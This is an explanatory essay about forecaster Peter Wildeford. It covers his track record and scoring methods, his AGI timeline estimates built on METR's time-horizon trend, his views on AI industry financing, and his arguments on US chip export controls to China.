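# Peter Wildeford on AI forecasting, timelines and US AI policy

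## His career and forecasting record up to 2026

Peter Wildeford is an American forecaster and AI policy advocate. He leads policy development at the AI Policy Network (AIPN), an advocacy group that works on AI safety in Washington, and writes The Power Law, a newsletter about AI, national security and world politics. He previously co-founded two research organizations, Rethink Priorities and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). He published his older writing under the name Peter Hurford.

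A forecaster puts a numerical probability on a precisely described event, and the outcome counts for or against the forecaster's public record. Wildeford has done this for years, and people consult him largely because he does it well. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and picks the questions for a yearly prediction contest, wrote in *Open Thread 419* that he often relies on Wildeford's blogging for his own geopolitical opinions. Wildeford's record is also part of why people trust his arguments about chip exports and regulation, and his estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) will arrive. It therefore matters how he built that record and what sort of questions it includes.

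### From data science to AI policy

Wildeford began as a data scientist and spent five years in industry, at companies including DataRobot, Avant and Clearcover. He also competed on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. He finished in the top 1% of five of them, according to Clearer Thinking's *Forecasting the things that matter* (2022), a podcast interview with the host Spencer Greenberg.

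His next job, as co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities, came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. He told Greenberg that the group was part think tank, part research organization and part consultancy. Its staff worked on animal welfare, on health and poverty in poorer countries, and on the long-term future. A typical question was which animal welfare measures might be worth putting on the ballot in California, where voters had already banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Wildeford thought the group differed from ordinary consultancies mainly because it was willing to say how confident it was in each claim, and to tell a funder that a good project still fell short of the funder's bar.

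He then moved into AI policy at IAPS, a think tank. In his Effective Altruism Forum profile, *Peter Wildeford*, he explains that AI "is moving very quickly and we need to help the government keep up!" In the second half of 2025 he went from Chief Advisory Executive to Chief Strategy Officer. IAPS announced the change in *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*. He said the new post would let him focus on the organization's future strategy.

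He did not stay in it long. He was still appearing under the IAPS name on a year-end review show that AI:AM's *Peter Wildeford* dates to December 17, 2025. His newsletter biography still read "I work at IAPS" in about mid-March 2026, when Reletter's directory page, *The Power Law*, copied it. By the start of May, the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology* was introducing him as AIPN's Head of Policy. He therefore probably moved in the spring of 2026, though people are often slow to update their biographies. He does not seem to have kept a role at IAPS. His mentor profile for a research fellowship, MATS's *Peter Wildeford*, lists IAPS under what he did "previously" and AIPN as his only current employer.

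In 2026 Wildeford moved from IAPS, a think tank, to AIPN, which exists to win support for particular policies. He now forecasts AI while holding a job that depends on persuading people about it. This doesn't make his forecasts wrong, but it gives him the kind of incentive that he wants public scorekeeping to keep in check.

Wildeford has published The Power Law during both jobs. It is free, comes out about twice a week and had reached 61 issues by March 2026. Two IAPS researchers, Oscar Delaney and Erich Grunewald, also write for it. Grunewald, for example, wrote a guest post arguing for paying whistleblowers who report export violations, which was not a statement of Wildeford's position.

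### How he forecasts

Wildeford explained his approach at length in the Greenberg interview, which was released in October 2022 but recorded months earlier, as the Omicron variant of COVID was first spreading. He began by saying he would trust someone without a degree whose last five claims were right over a Harvard graduate whose last five were wrong. He complained that opinion columnists could be wrong repeatedly and keep their readers, because nobody could check a column full of "probably" and "soon."

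Wildeford thought that a checkable prediction needs a specific percentage and criteria fixed in advance. "Omicron will be a big deal" lacks both, unlike "There is a 20% chance that US cases will exceed 200,000 a week by a given date." After a forecaster makes a hundred predictions at 20%, anyone can count whether about twenty came true. He also thought people should feel free not to forecast, as long as they then stopped opining on the subject.

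The newsletter does not always meet this standard. In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, a post from late February 2026, Wildeford analyzed the US military's threats against the AI company Anthropic on the day the Pentagon's deadline expired. He called the threats "likely illegal" and recommended what Congress should do, but gave no probabilities for what would happen next. A reader asked in the comments for the odds that the Pentagon would cancel the contract or carry out either of its threats. Much of The Power Law is policy argument of this kind, and the contest results are little evidence of how good it is.

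When Wildeford forecasts, he first looks for a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. If a type of government has fallen in one year out of twenty, 5% is a sensible first guess for next year, before any news comes in. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, a forecaster's review of his own entries, contains a good example. Asked whether US deportations would at least double within a year, the forecaster estimated that a bureaucracy doubles its output in a single year about one time in thirteen, and he did much better on the question than the crowd.

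Forecasters have a blunter, half-joking slogan for the same idea, "nothing ever happens," which refers to the habit of betting on the status quo. Dramatic events get attention far out of proportion to how often they happen on schedule. Polymarket, a prediction market company, used the slogan in the headline of its September 2025 interview with Wildeford about his strategy. In *Peter Wildeford*, his feed on the social network Bluesky, Wildeford (2025) advertised the interview as about "why all your hot takes are probably wrong."

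Base rates can fail badly, as they did in a forecast Wildeford described to Greenberg. Wildeford's brother had predicted with extreme confidence that the rioters of January 6, 2021 would not get into the Senate building. The base rate was close to zero because nothing like it had happened since the War of 1812, but the rioters got in. Wildeford thought the reasoning had been sound, but a very low base rate does not justify a forecast of almost zero when a crowd is already gathering outside.

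Adjusting a forecast for such news is called updating, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate odds of three to one, or 75%. Then a poll comes out that is five times as likely if the candidate is going to win as if the candidate is going to lose. Multiplying three by five gives odds of fifteen to one, or about 94%. Greenberg walked through this example, and Wildeford admitted that he has trouble thinking in odds and usually converts from percentages, multiplies, and converts back.

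He also uses prediction markets, where traders buy a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. Wildeford likes that these markets move money from bad forecasters to good ones. In 2021, some prices for the 2024 US elections looked wrong to him, but he thought fees and the long wait would outweigh the profit from betting. For the same reason, he considered markets useful only for events one or two years ahead. Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts for points instead of money, can host questions that stay open for decades. He called it a "reputation market" and thought its main weakness was that people who forecast badly and then quietly leave face no real consequences.

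### How forecasters keep score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, so an average above 0.25 is worse than always saying 50%. Wildeford said in the Greenberg interview that his average was 0.159. He had posted 255 predictions on Twitter since the start of 2021, and 149 of them had resolved.

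He warned against comparing that figure with anyone else's unless both people had answered similar questions, and the Entropic Thoughts author's results support this. That author placed 17th out of 378 in one tournament with a score of 0.23, but only 138th out of 2,087 with a better score of 0.21 in another, where the questions were easier.

Calibration is easier to compare. Of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Wildeford said his yes-or-no forecasts were fairly well calibrated, after a first year that he described as "very atrocious." But the ranges that should have contained the true number 80% of the time did so only about 70% of the time, and he concluded that they were systematically too narrow.

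The choice of scoring rule determines how much one badly wrong forecast hurts a forecaster's record. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, so a person who says 99% and is wrong (0.98) does barely better than one who says 99.99% and is wrong (just under 1). The main alternative, the logarithmic score, has no upper limit. Its penalty is about 4.6 in the first case and 9.2 in the second, and it keeps growing as the forecaster approaches certainty. Wildeford joked that under this rule the Senate forecast would have ended his brother's forecasting career. He said he had no firm view on which rule is best, but that any reasonable one is better than keeping no score.

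The capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in January 2026 shows how betting that nothing will happen can miss badly on one question and still score well overall. Shortly before the US raid, Fortune (2026) reported, Polymarket had put the chance of his capture by the end of the month as low as 5.5%, and the rival market Kalshi had put the chance of his leaving office by then at 7%. A forecaster who had copied the 5.5% would have scored 0.89 on the question, a very poor result on a scale where lower is better. But events at 5.5% should happen about once in eighteen tries. Over eighteen such questions with one surprise, someone who says 5.5% each time averages 0.05, which is still better than the 0.11 averaged by someone who says 30% each time. The planners had also kept the raid from senior members of Congress, so a forecaster working from public information had little to update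 on. The trader who did profit, from an account less than a week old, drew suspicions of insider trading. Wildeford wrote a Power Law post about what might follow the capture.

### The contest record

Wildeford's best-known results come from the Astral Codex Ten forecasting contest. For the 2025 edition, Alexander chose questions on geopolitics, technology and economics, and Metaculus offered $10,000 in prizes and set a deadline of January 31. Entrants had to submit their forecasts up to eleven months before the questions resolved, so the contest rewarded good first estimates and gave no credit for later updates.

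The Entropic Thoughts author counted 32 yes-or-no questions that reached a definite answer. They included whether Argentina's poverty rate would fall, whether the US government would release more documents about Jeffrey Epstein, and whether Elon Musk would stop advising Donald Trump and face Trump's public criticism. The crowd's combined forecast averaged a Brier score of 0.17. The author, who scored 0.21, considered the crowd's result very impressive.

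Wildeford came 20th in the 2022 contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022*. The 2023 contest had a Blind Mode, in which people answered quickly without looking at other forecasts, and a Full Mode, in which they could research without a time limit and draw on what others had said. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* put him 12th in Full Mode and 65th in Blind Mode. He came 12th again in 2024 and first in 2025, out of 2,975 participants by Alexander's count or 4,557 by a count on Entropic Thoughts. The top finishers got about $100 each.

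The Blind Mode result is the weakest of these and perhaps the most informative. At roughly the 98th percentile, it was still very good, but slightly outside the "top 1% every year since 2022" that Wildeford claims in his newsletter byline. The gap between the two tracks suggests that much of his edge comes from research and weighing other people's forecasts, more than from snap judgment. This doesn't count against him, since anyone who consults him wants the researched answer.

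Wildeford ranked 40th on Metaculus's all-time leaderboard at the time of the Greenberg interview, and by 2026 his MATS profile described him as a top-20 forecaster on the site. A Polymarket headline in September 2025 called him the "#3 Top Forecaster."

Luck plays a large part in any single contest. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% on each of 32 unrelated questions should average a Brier score of 0.16, but chance will typically move that score up or down by about 0.04. That is as large as the gap between the 2025 crowd and the Entropic Thoughts author, who came 218th. Entrants share some of this luck because they answer the same questions, but much of it remains. The same author finished 2nd of 838 in one quarterly tournament and 552nd of 709 in the next. Wildeford's first place would therefore prove little on its own, but his four strong finishes in a row are much harder to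 attribute to chance.

### From one-year questions to long-range ones

These contests test whether someone can judge many separate questions that have clear criteria and resolve within a year. A forecast about AI over ten or twenty years differs in nearly all these respects. It is one question instead of thirty-two, there is no obvious base rate for a new kind of technology, and the result comes too late to help the forecaster improve. One result per decade is also too few to establish a forecasting record, which Wildeford told Greenberg takes about a year of practice and another year of serious forecasting.

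His documented weakness, which he discussed in that interview, was giving ranges that were too narrow. This matters for AGI because a forecast of when it will arrive is a range. He also discussed forecasting a date by dividing the future into periods and giving each a probability, with an open-ended period at the end for "later than all of these." He said that how much probability to put in that last period was "kind of an unsolved problem." This is a large part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive, since skeptics put most of their probability in the last period.

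Wildeford's rule of thumb that "nothing ever happens" is also in tension with his subject. The rule wins forecasting contests because most years resemble the one before. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy expects that pattern to break, and needs evidence from outside the contests to justify this. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Wildeford drew on trends in AI test results to argue that AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology. His record is a reason to expect that he handles such evidence carefully, but it cannot show that the trends will continue.

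### AI systems as forecasters

The bots GreeneiBot2 and metac-o1+asknews came 9th and 11th in the mostly human contest that Wildeford won. Alexander cited work from the Forecasting Research Institute suggesting that bots would overtake people in late 2026.

In 2021 Wildeford thought human judgment would continue to have a place in forecasting. He said people do best where there is too little data to build a good algorithm, and pointed to the pandemic, when simple intuitive forecasts often beat elaborate models of case numbers. Those models could only project past numbers forward. A bot built on a language model can read the news, look up how often similar events have happened and write out its reasons, much as Wildeford does, and it can do this for thousands of questions at once.

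The bots' 2025 placings probably understate what such systems can do now. Entries closed in January 2025, and the second bot's name suggests it used o1, an OpenAI model released the month before. A system that is now nearly two years old beat all but ten of the 2,975 entrants. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Wildeford discussed when AI will surpass human forecasters. If the institute's estimate is right, this is happening about now, and it will happen first on short, well-defined questions like the ones he became known for forecasting.

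## When he expects AGI and how the estimate has moved

Wildeford's clearest public estimate of when AGI will arrive is a median of 2033, which he gave in August 2025. He has since moved it later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a spring 2026 comparison of researchers' forecasts, includes him among those who pushed their dates back between 2025 and 2026.

Such dates mean little without a definition of AGI. FutureSearch used a demanding definition: AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It acknowledged that this definition only loosely fit some of the forecasters it included. Wildeford's August post gave neither a definition nor a range, which is surprising since he asks other people for precise criteria.

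### The trend METR measured

Much of Wildeford's reasoning about when AGI will arrive starts from a result that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published in March 2025. METR timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it estimated the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model may finish tasks of that length much faster than people do, but it fails at about half of them.

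METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that trend continued, within five years AI agents would complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks.

Wildeford (2025) responded to the paper that April in *Forecaster reacts*. He used the paper's data to map a range of futures and to turn a trend in software into a broader forecast of how much work AI would automate. He mainly doubted whether software is a fair sample of that work. He guessed that software skills "overestimate total progress on AGI" because they are easier to train than other skills. A computer can test a program automatically, unlike the results of most work, so a model can try something, see the error message and try again thousands of times.

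In a podcast interview that spring, Wildeford used his own appearance as an example of work with delayed feedback. He could not tell while talking whether listeners would like the episode, and he would find out too late to improve it. METR's tasks were also self-contained and clearly specified, while people at work have to coordinate with each other and often figure out what they are trying to do. But he warned listeners not to conclude that the paper was worthless. He had been a professional software engineer, and AI could already do many software tasks better than he could.

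### From a trend to a date

A simple calculation shows how a trend like METR's becomes a date. The number of doublings needed to get from one horizon to another is

doublings = log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

The best models had a horizon of about one hour in early 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching a horizon that long takes log₂(167), or about 7.4, doublings. At seven months each, they would take 52 months, ending in the summer of 2029. Progress also appeared to have sped up since 2024 in METR's data, to a doubling about every four months. At that pace, the doublings would take 30 months, ending in the autumn of 2027.

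The forecast date depends as much on how AGI is defined as on how fast AI improves. If AGI requires a horizon of a working year instead of a month, that adds 3.6 doublings, or between 14 and 25 months. Requiring the AI to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time delays the date further. Forecasters who accept every number METR published can therefore still disagree by several years.

Over longer periods, the result becomes extremely sensitive to the assumed doubling time. If AI can complete one-hour tasks now and that length doubles every seven months, in ten years it would reach about 70 years of full-time work. If it doubles every four months, it would reach more than 500,000 years. When people discussed Wildeford's post on the forum Hacker News, one reader joked that by 2035 AI would complete tasks that take people millennia. Another pointed out that an exponential curve looks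 very much like the bottom half of an S-curve, which later flattens out.

A third reader responded to Wildeford's doubt about software by arguing that it hardly matters whether programming represents other work, because programming is what speeds up AI research. An AI that is hopeless at interpreting a child's drawing could still help to build a successor that is good at it. Wildeford accepted this possibility in the spring interview, saying that AI skilled at programming might develop stronger AI systems and that this could become "a runaway feedback loop." Such a loop would bring AGI earlier, so the date depends heavily on whether that effect outweighs the delay he expects from messy work.

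### Doubts about the measure

Critics have also questioned how reliable the trend is. Most of the points on METR's graph depend on a set of tasks called HCAST. About 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, so models may have seen the answers in training. It is unclear how many of those tasks METR used for the graph.

METR's sample is also small at the task lengths most relevant to recent models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. A single extra success on those tasks raises a model's success rate on them by seven percentage points. That could make one model look better than an equally good one, though it is a less convincing explanation for a trend that lasted six years.

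METR (2026) noted that most projects that take people months require collaboration, which its tasks do not include. It could not say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job independently or would still need feedback from a manager, because no task involved interaction with a person. METR's measure is therefore least informative about the long horizons that matter most for AGI.

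Some skeptics have changed their minds. The blog post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people who used METR's graph to justify expecting AGI before 2030. METR's extrapolation, which the post quoted, put the 167-hour horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. In 2026 the author added a note at the top saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

### His response to AI 2027

The best-known short timeline of 2025 was AI 2027, a month-by-month story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Superintelligent AI would far exceed the best humans at almost every mental task. Wildeford called the story "a really excellent meticulous piece of work" in the spring interview. He agreed with critics that it was science fiction, but thought it was hard science fiction, which sticks to what technical analysis suggests is plausible.

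He objected that a detailed story requires many things to go a particular way. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Wildeford said that no forecaster gets a hundred out of a hundred claims right, so readers should treat the scenario as something to prepare for and expect parts of it to be wrong. The authors did not disagree much, since the story was not their median forecast either.

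A separate dispute concerned the calculations behind the story. The authors gave substantial weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time, AI reaches the 167-hour horizon in about 38 months instead of 52, and the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months. It can reasonably be argued, as METR acknowledged, that AGI should have an infinite horizon, so growth would have to speed up at some point. But the authors' later model is highly sensitive to how it speeds up, and there is little data on that.

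### GPT-5 and the 2033 median

Many people had expected GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to be a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In his post *GPT-5*, Wildeford called the model an incremental step that should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations. He had predicted that METR would measure GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes. Wildeford wrote that AI progress was "moving exactly as fast as I thought before," so he kept his median estimate for AGI at 2033.

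The release did lead him to reject some people's view that reinforcement learning could be scaled up very quickly. In this method, a model practices on problems and the training rewards correct answers. Developers partly rely on it to train models that reason at length before answering, such as o3, which OpenAI had demonstrated in December 2024 with far better test results than expected. Wildeford reasoned that if the method could be scaled up that quickly, GPT-5 should have been a leap, and it wasn't.

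He was less sure what was driving the trend. Until about 2023, developers improved models mainly by training them on more text with more computing power. By 2025 they could also use more reinforcement learning, let the model think longer about each question, or give it tools such as web search. Wildeford did not know whether the first method still worked well or how much more the newer ones would improve models. He also noted that benchmarks favor well-specified tasks with checkable answers, the kind that reinforcement learning helps with most. METR's tasks have the same bias, so GPT-5's place on the trend was weaker evidence about AGI than about software.

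A reader of the post pointed out that a model that performed exactly as expected should have moved Wildeford's median slightly later. Forecasts of when something will happen usually have a long tail of late dates, which makes the mean later than the median. A result that matches the trend should make the forecaster more certain without changing the mean, so the median should move slightly closer to the mean. For a median eight years away, a modest gain in certainty might add about half a year.

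### "We're not getting AGI in 2027"

Wildeford said more bluntly that autumn, "We're not getting AGI in 2027." The remark is consistent with a median of 2033, but he gave no percentage with it, so readers can't tell whether he thought the chance was 10% or 1%. It can't be scored until the end of 2027, and progress in 2026 made it look less likely to be right.

Early in 2026, METR measured a time horizon of about 14 hours for a new model. That was 2.6 doublings above GPT-5's horizon in roughly half a year, when a doubling every seven months would have produced about one. Going from 14 hours to a working month would take 3.6 more doublings. The horizon would reach that length in early 2028 if each doubling took seven months, or in the spring of 2027 if each took four.

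Forecasters seem to have been slow to adjust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a 2026 survey about the stricter 80% horizon, then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) expected 2028. Getting from 1.5 to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, or about 17 months even at the old pace, so the experts were forecasting a marked slowdown.

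There were also tentative signs of the feedback loop Wildeford had described. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists "AI starts to build itself… maybe" among the year's developments. Kokotajlo's median estimate in 2026 was that AI assistance doubled coding speed. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 4% to 20%, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

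Longer time horizons and faster coding both count against Wildeford's remark, but they concern software. It is harder to tell whether AI can do work that lacks clear instructions or quick feedback. 80,000 Hours describes soaring AI revenue and a breakthrough in mathematics, but also says AI still had trouble running a business. Under FutureSearch's definition, AI would have to overcome that kind of weakness across most cognitive work, and do it cheaply, within about a year. Wildeford may well be right about 2027, but anyone making the same remark today would need to defend it more carefully.

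Everyone in FutureSearch's comparison who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Not everyone revised, so Wildeford may not have changed his.

In the spring 2025 interview, Wildeford said that by around 2031 he might have little to add to forecasts made by AI. This matched the Metaculus community's estimate at the time. Later contest results for AI forecasting bots suggest that it will happen years sooner.

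### Jobs

In the April 2026 Future of Life Institute interview, Wildeford argued that AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology. This implies that investment in AI will be profitable and that AI will cause unusually large disruption, including to jobs. A normal technology would spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and give people time to adapt.

In the spring 2025 interview, he had explained how he thought this might affect jobs, while stressing that he was not an economist. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had begun to include AI in its employment projections, but assumed technology would change at about its past pace. Wildeford thought gradual change was unlikely because companies were adopting existing AI while developers were releasing more capable AI every few months.

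He expected the first signs to appear in hiring. A company might dismiss no one but advertise fewer jobs or not replace people who left. He also described how AI could instead increase employment. If AI makes each translator far more productive, translation becomes cheaper, and customers may buy so much more of it that the number of translators rises. Something similar may have happened to bank tellers, because cash machines made it cheaper to open new branches.

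Wildeford also said he would expect rapid change if AI agents could handle everyday chores, such as booking flights, by the end of 2025. If they were still poor at this, widespread effects on jobs might take decades instead of years. In his GPT-5 post he still found progress on such agents "underwhelming," which may help explain why he was not moving his dates earlier.

### The money and the data centers

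Wildeford has done well at forecasting AI companies' revenue. In August 2025 he expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to end the year with a combined annualized revenue (December's revenue times twelve) of $32 billion. Projections at the start of the year had been about $17 billion. The actual figure was about $30.5 billion.

He was more worried about how the industry was paying for its growth. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shows Us The Money* quotes Wildeford calling the deal "revenue round-tripping at an unprecedented scale," because Nvidia was giving a customer money that would come back as sales. He thought this would work well if the boom continued but "could quickly unravel if AI is a bubble."

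One research firm estimated that OpenAI would spend $35 on Nvidia chips for every $10 that Nvidia invested. Nvidia would therefore fund about 29% of the purchases, and OpenAI would have to get the rest from customers, lenders and other investors.

Wildeford's broader concern was that the US economy had become "a leveraged bet on AGI happening." Nvidia alone made up 7% of the US stock market, so its losses would reach many people who had never chosen to invest in AI. He also called the S&P 500 "a giant AGI bet" in the subtitle of his September 25 newsletter post, *OpenAI, NVIDIA, and Oracle*. Zvi disagreed that the bet was leveraged, because Nvidia was investing its own profits instead of borrowed money. He thought a collapse in AI valuations would hurt the company only roughly in proportion to the fall.

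In the same comments, Wildeford predicted that OpenAI's 10-gigawatt cluster would be running around 2027 or 2028, and that it might train models 20 to 100 times larger than GPT-5. He soon withdrew the date on the forum LessWrong, writing that he "spoke too quickly" and had been confused. He apologized and promised more careful predictions. The public correction is to his credit, but he had given a date for a huge construction project before checking the basis for it.

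## Chip export controls and competition with China since DeepSeek

Wildeford opposes selling China the chips that the most capable AI systems need. The United States restricts such sales through export controls, which ban selling certain chips and tools abroad or require a license to do so. The argument for these controls is that a developer with too little compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, trains weaker models and has trouble serving many customers at once. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design the best chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. China can't yet make chips as good in large numbers, so restricting sales preserves an American lead.

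This works only if the restrictions don't push China into making good chips much sooner. Wildeford addressed that point in December 2025, when President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Zvi's *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* quotes him as writing that the sales would give China chips about two years ahead of what it could make, and would not slow its own development much. If selling chips barely slows Chinese chipmakers, the US loses little by refusing to sell them.

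### What DeepSeek showed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download. It came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Investors panicked several days later. *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, a roundup of reactions, reported that Nvidia's shares were down 11% on the news. It also quotes Wildeford, who wrote that seeing everyone lose their minds "does not reassure me that we will handle AI progress well."

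Many people concluded that export controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress, because engineers who couldn't buy more chips were learning to use the ones they had more efficiently. Meanwhile American companies were losing sales.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) disagreed, for two reasons. First, the US introduced the controls in 2022, but they had little effect until October 2023, and Nvidia's newest chips had only just begun to reach American data centers. The gap between the US and China could therefore widen again. Second, training one impressive model takes far less compute than serving billions of people. DeepSeek had cast doubt on the hope that export controls could stop China from training any highly capable model, but the controls could still slow the spread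 of AI through China's economy and military.

Efficiency is also a weaker substitute for chips than it seems, because when DeepSeek publishes a method that gets more out of each chip, American companies can use it on many more chips. According to Zvi, DeepSeek has repeatedly made clear that compute limits what it can do, and its paper on a later model, v3.2, made clear that more compute would have made that model far more capable.

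### From a worldwide rule to the H20

The Biden administration had published a much broader rule in its last weeks, the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have governed exports of AI chips and the trained parameters of AI models to the whole world. The Trump administration announced on May 12, 2025 that it would rescind the framework, days before companies had to comply. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* describes the series of large chip deals with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates that followed, announced while Trump was touring the region. If the investments were as big as advertised, they would be far larger than most other AI projects.

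Supporters of such deals argued that the Gulf states would otherwise buy Chinese chips and run Chinese models on them. Zvi thought this was unlikely because Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could not supply enough. Another risk is that Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centers without importing any. This became the main dispute about export controls in late 2026.

The 2025 argument over sales to China itself was about the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just under the limits of earlier US rules. In April, the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* argued that H20 sales already broke a separate restriction on supplying Chinese supercomputers, so the government only had to inform Nvidia of this. Shortly afterward, Nvidia disclosed that the government had done so.

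The ban lasted about three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on July 10, and the administration soon said it would license H20 sales after all. In *Back to the Future*, Rhodium Group describes the new aim as keeping China dependent on American technology, but doubts that China would cooperate, since its government was trying to end that dependence. In August the government secured 15% of the revenue from the sales. Jennifer Lind, a scholar of international relations, told Fortune (2025) that decisions made on "political whim" were ruinous for export controls.

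Wildeford published *Z.ai and Huawei aren't defeating US export controls* on August 6, between the reversal and the revenue deal. Z.ai is a Chinese AI developer whose models people often cited as further evidence that the controls had failed. In the subtitle, he warned that loosening restrictions "would surrender America's technological advantage."

Nvidia disagreed, arguing that lost sales would leave it with less money for research and that foreign customers would design American technology out of their products. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* reported the most direct reply, from Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Allen said that in 2020, before the US had restricted any Nvidia chips, Beijing told Chinese industry to stop using foreign technology within three years. If Allen is right,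 Nvidia was going to lose the Chinese market anyway, and the controls have protected the company by keeping Huawei from becoming a stronger competitor.

Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, makes a more careful version of Nvidia's case. He argues that tighter controls strengthen China's incentives to develop its own AI because they make scarce resources scarcer. This is compatible with Allen's history, since a policy can begin before the controls and still get more money and urgency because of them. But China also needs equipment to make chips, and the controls deny it that equipment, so the outcome depends on how much Chinese factories can produce.

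### How many chips Huawei can make

A US Commerce Department official put Huawei's 2025 output of advanced AI chips at 200,000, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, while other estimates were closer to a million. Nvidia was making roughly 10 million, so Huawei was making between 2% and 10% as many. Huawei's output was an even smaller fraction of Nvidia's when measured by processing power, because each Huawei chip was weaker.

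The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* made the comparison in processing power, with assumptions that deliberately favored Huawei:

| Year | Assumed Huawei output | Share of Nvidia's total processing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 chips | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2% |

Huawei's output doubles in the last year while its share halves, so Nvidia's total would have to roughly quadruple. These figures support Wildeford's claim about Huawei, at least for the quantity of compute. Huawei is struggling mainly because SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures its chips, can't buy the most advanced equipment and is stuck with older 7-nanometer technology.

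His claim about Z.ai now looks weaker. The US government put Z.ai on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in January 2025, which cut the company off from Nvidia's best chips. In 2026 Z.ai said it had trained its GLM-5 models on about 100,000 Huawei chips and no Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware reported that one of them, GLM-5.2, led the rankings of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On a test of command-line work it scored 81, compared with 85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware concluded that the controls had "evidently failed."

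The export controls failed if their purpose was to stop a blacklisted company from training a model nearly as good as the best American ones, but few careful defenders had promised that much after DeepSeek. Z.ai's training effort also shows how scarce chips still are in China. Z.ai used 100,000 chips to train one family of models, which is half of what Huawei could make in all of 2025 by the Commerce official's estimate. Other Chinese developers also need chips, as does everyone who wants to run the trained models.

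### The H200 decision

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers. He said the US government would receive 25% of the proceeds and promised "conditions that allow for continued strong National Security." Wildeford wondered publicly what those conditions would be and said this seemed important.

His other objections closely followed those of Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, so they are not an independent assessment. Besides the two-year advantage, Wildeford wrote that large exports would be enough for China to compete with American AI and cloud companies, and that the US was getting only its cut of the sales in return. One analysis expected H200 sales of $3.5 billion a quarter, which would bring the government a modest $875 million.

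The Institute for Progress added that exports would also leave American companies with fewer chips. Nvidia could already sell everything it made, so making H200s for China would take factory capacity away from American customers. The Institute also estimated that training models on a Chinese supercomputer made of H200s would cost about 50% more than on an American one with newer chips. This would be a real handicap, but a government willing to pay could overcome it.

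A reader of Zvi's post defended the sales on different grounds, arguing that trade gives both countries a reason to stay at peace and that China is less likely to endanger TSMC's factories in Taiwan if it benefits from them. The reader compared the controls to the American embargo that Japan's leaders found so threatening before Pearl Harbor. Wildeford's points about the H200 are all about who leads in AI, so someone who thinks chip sales noticeably reduce the risk of war could accept all his estimates and still want to sell.

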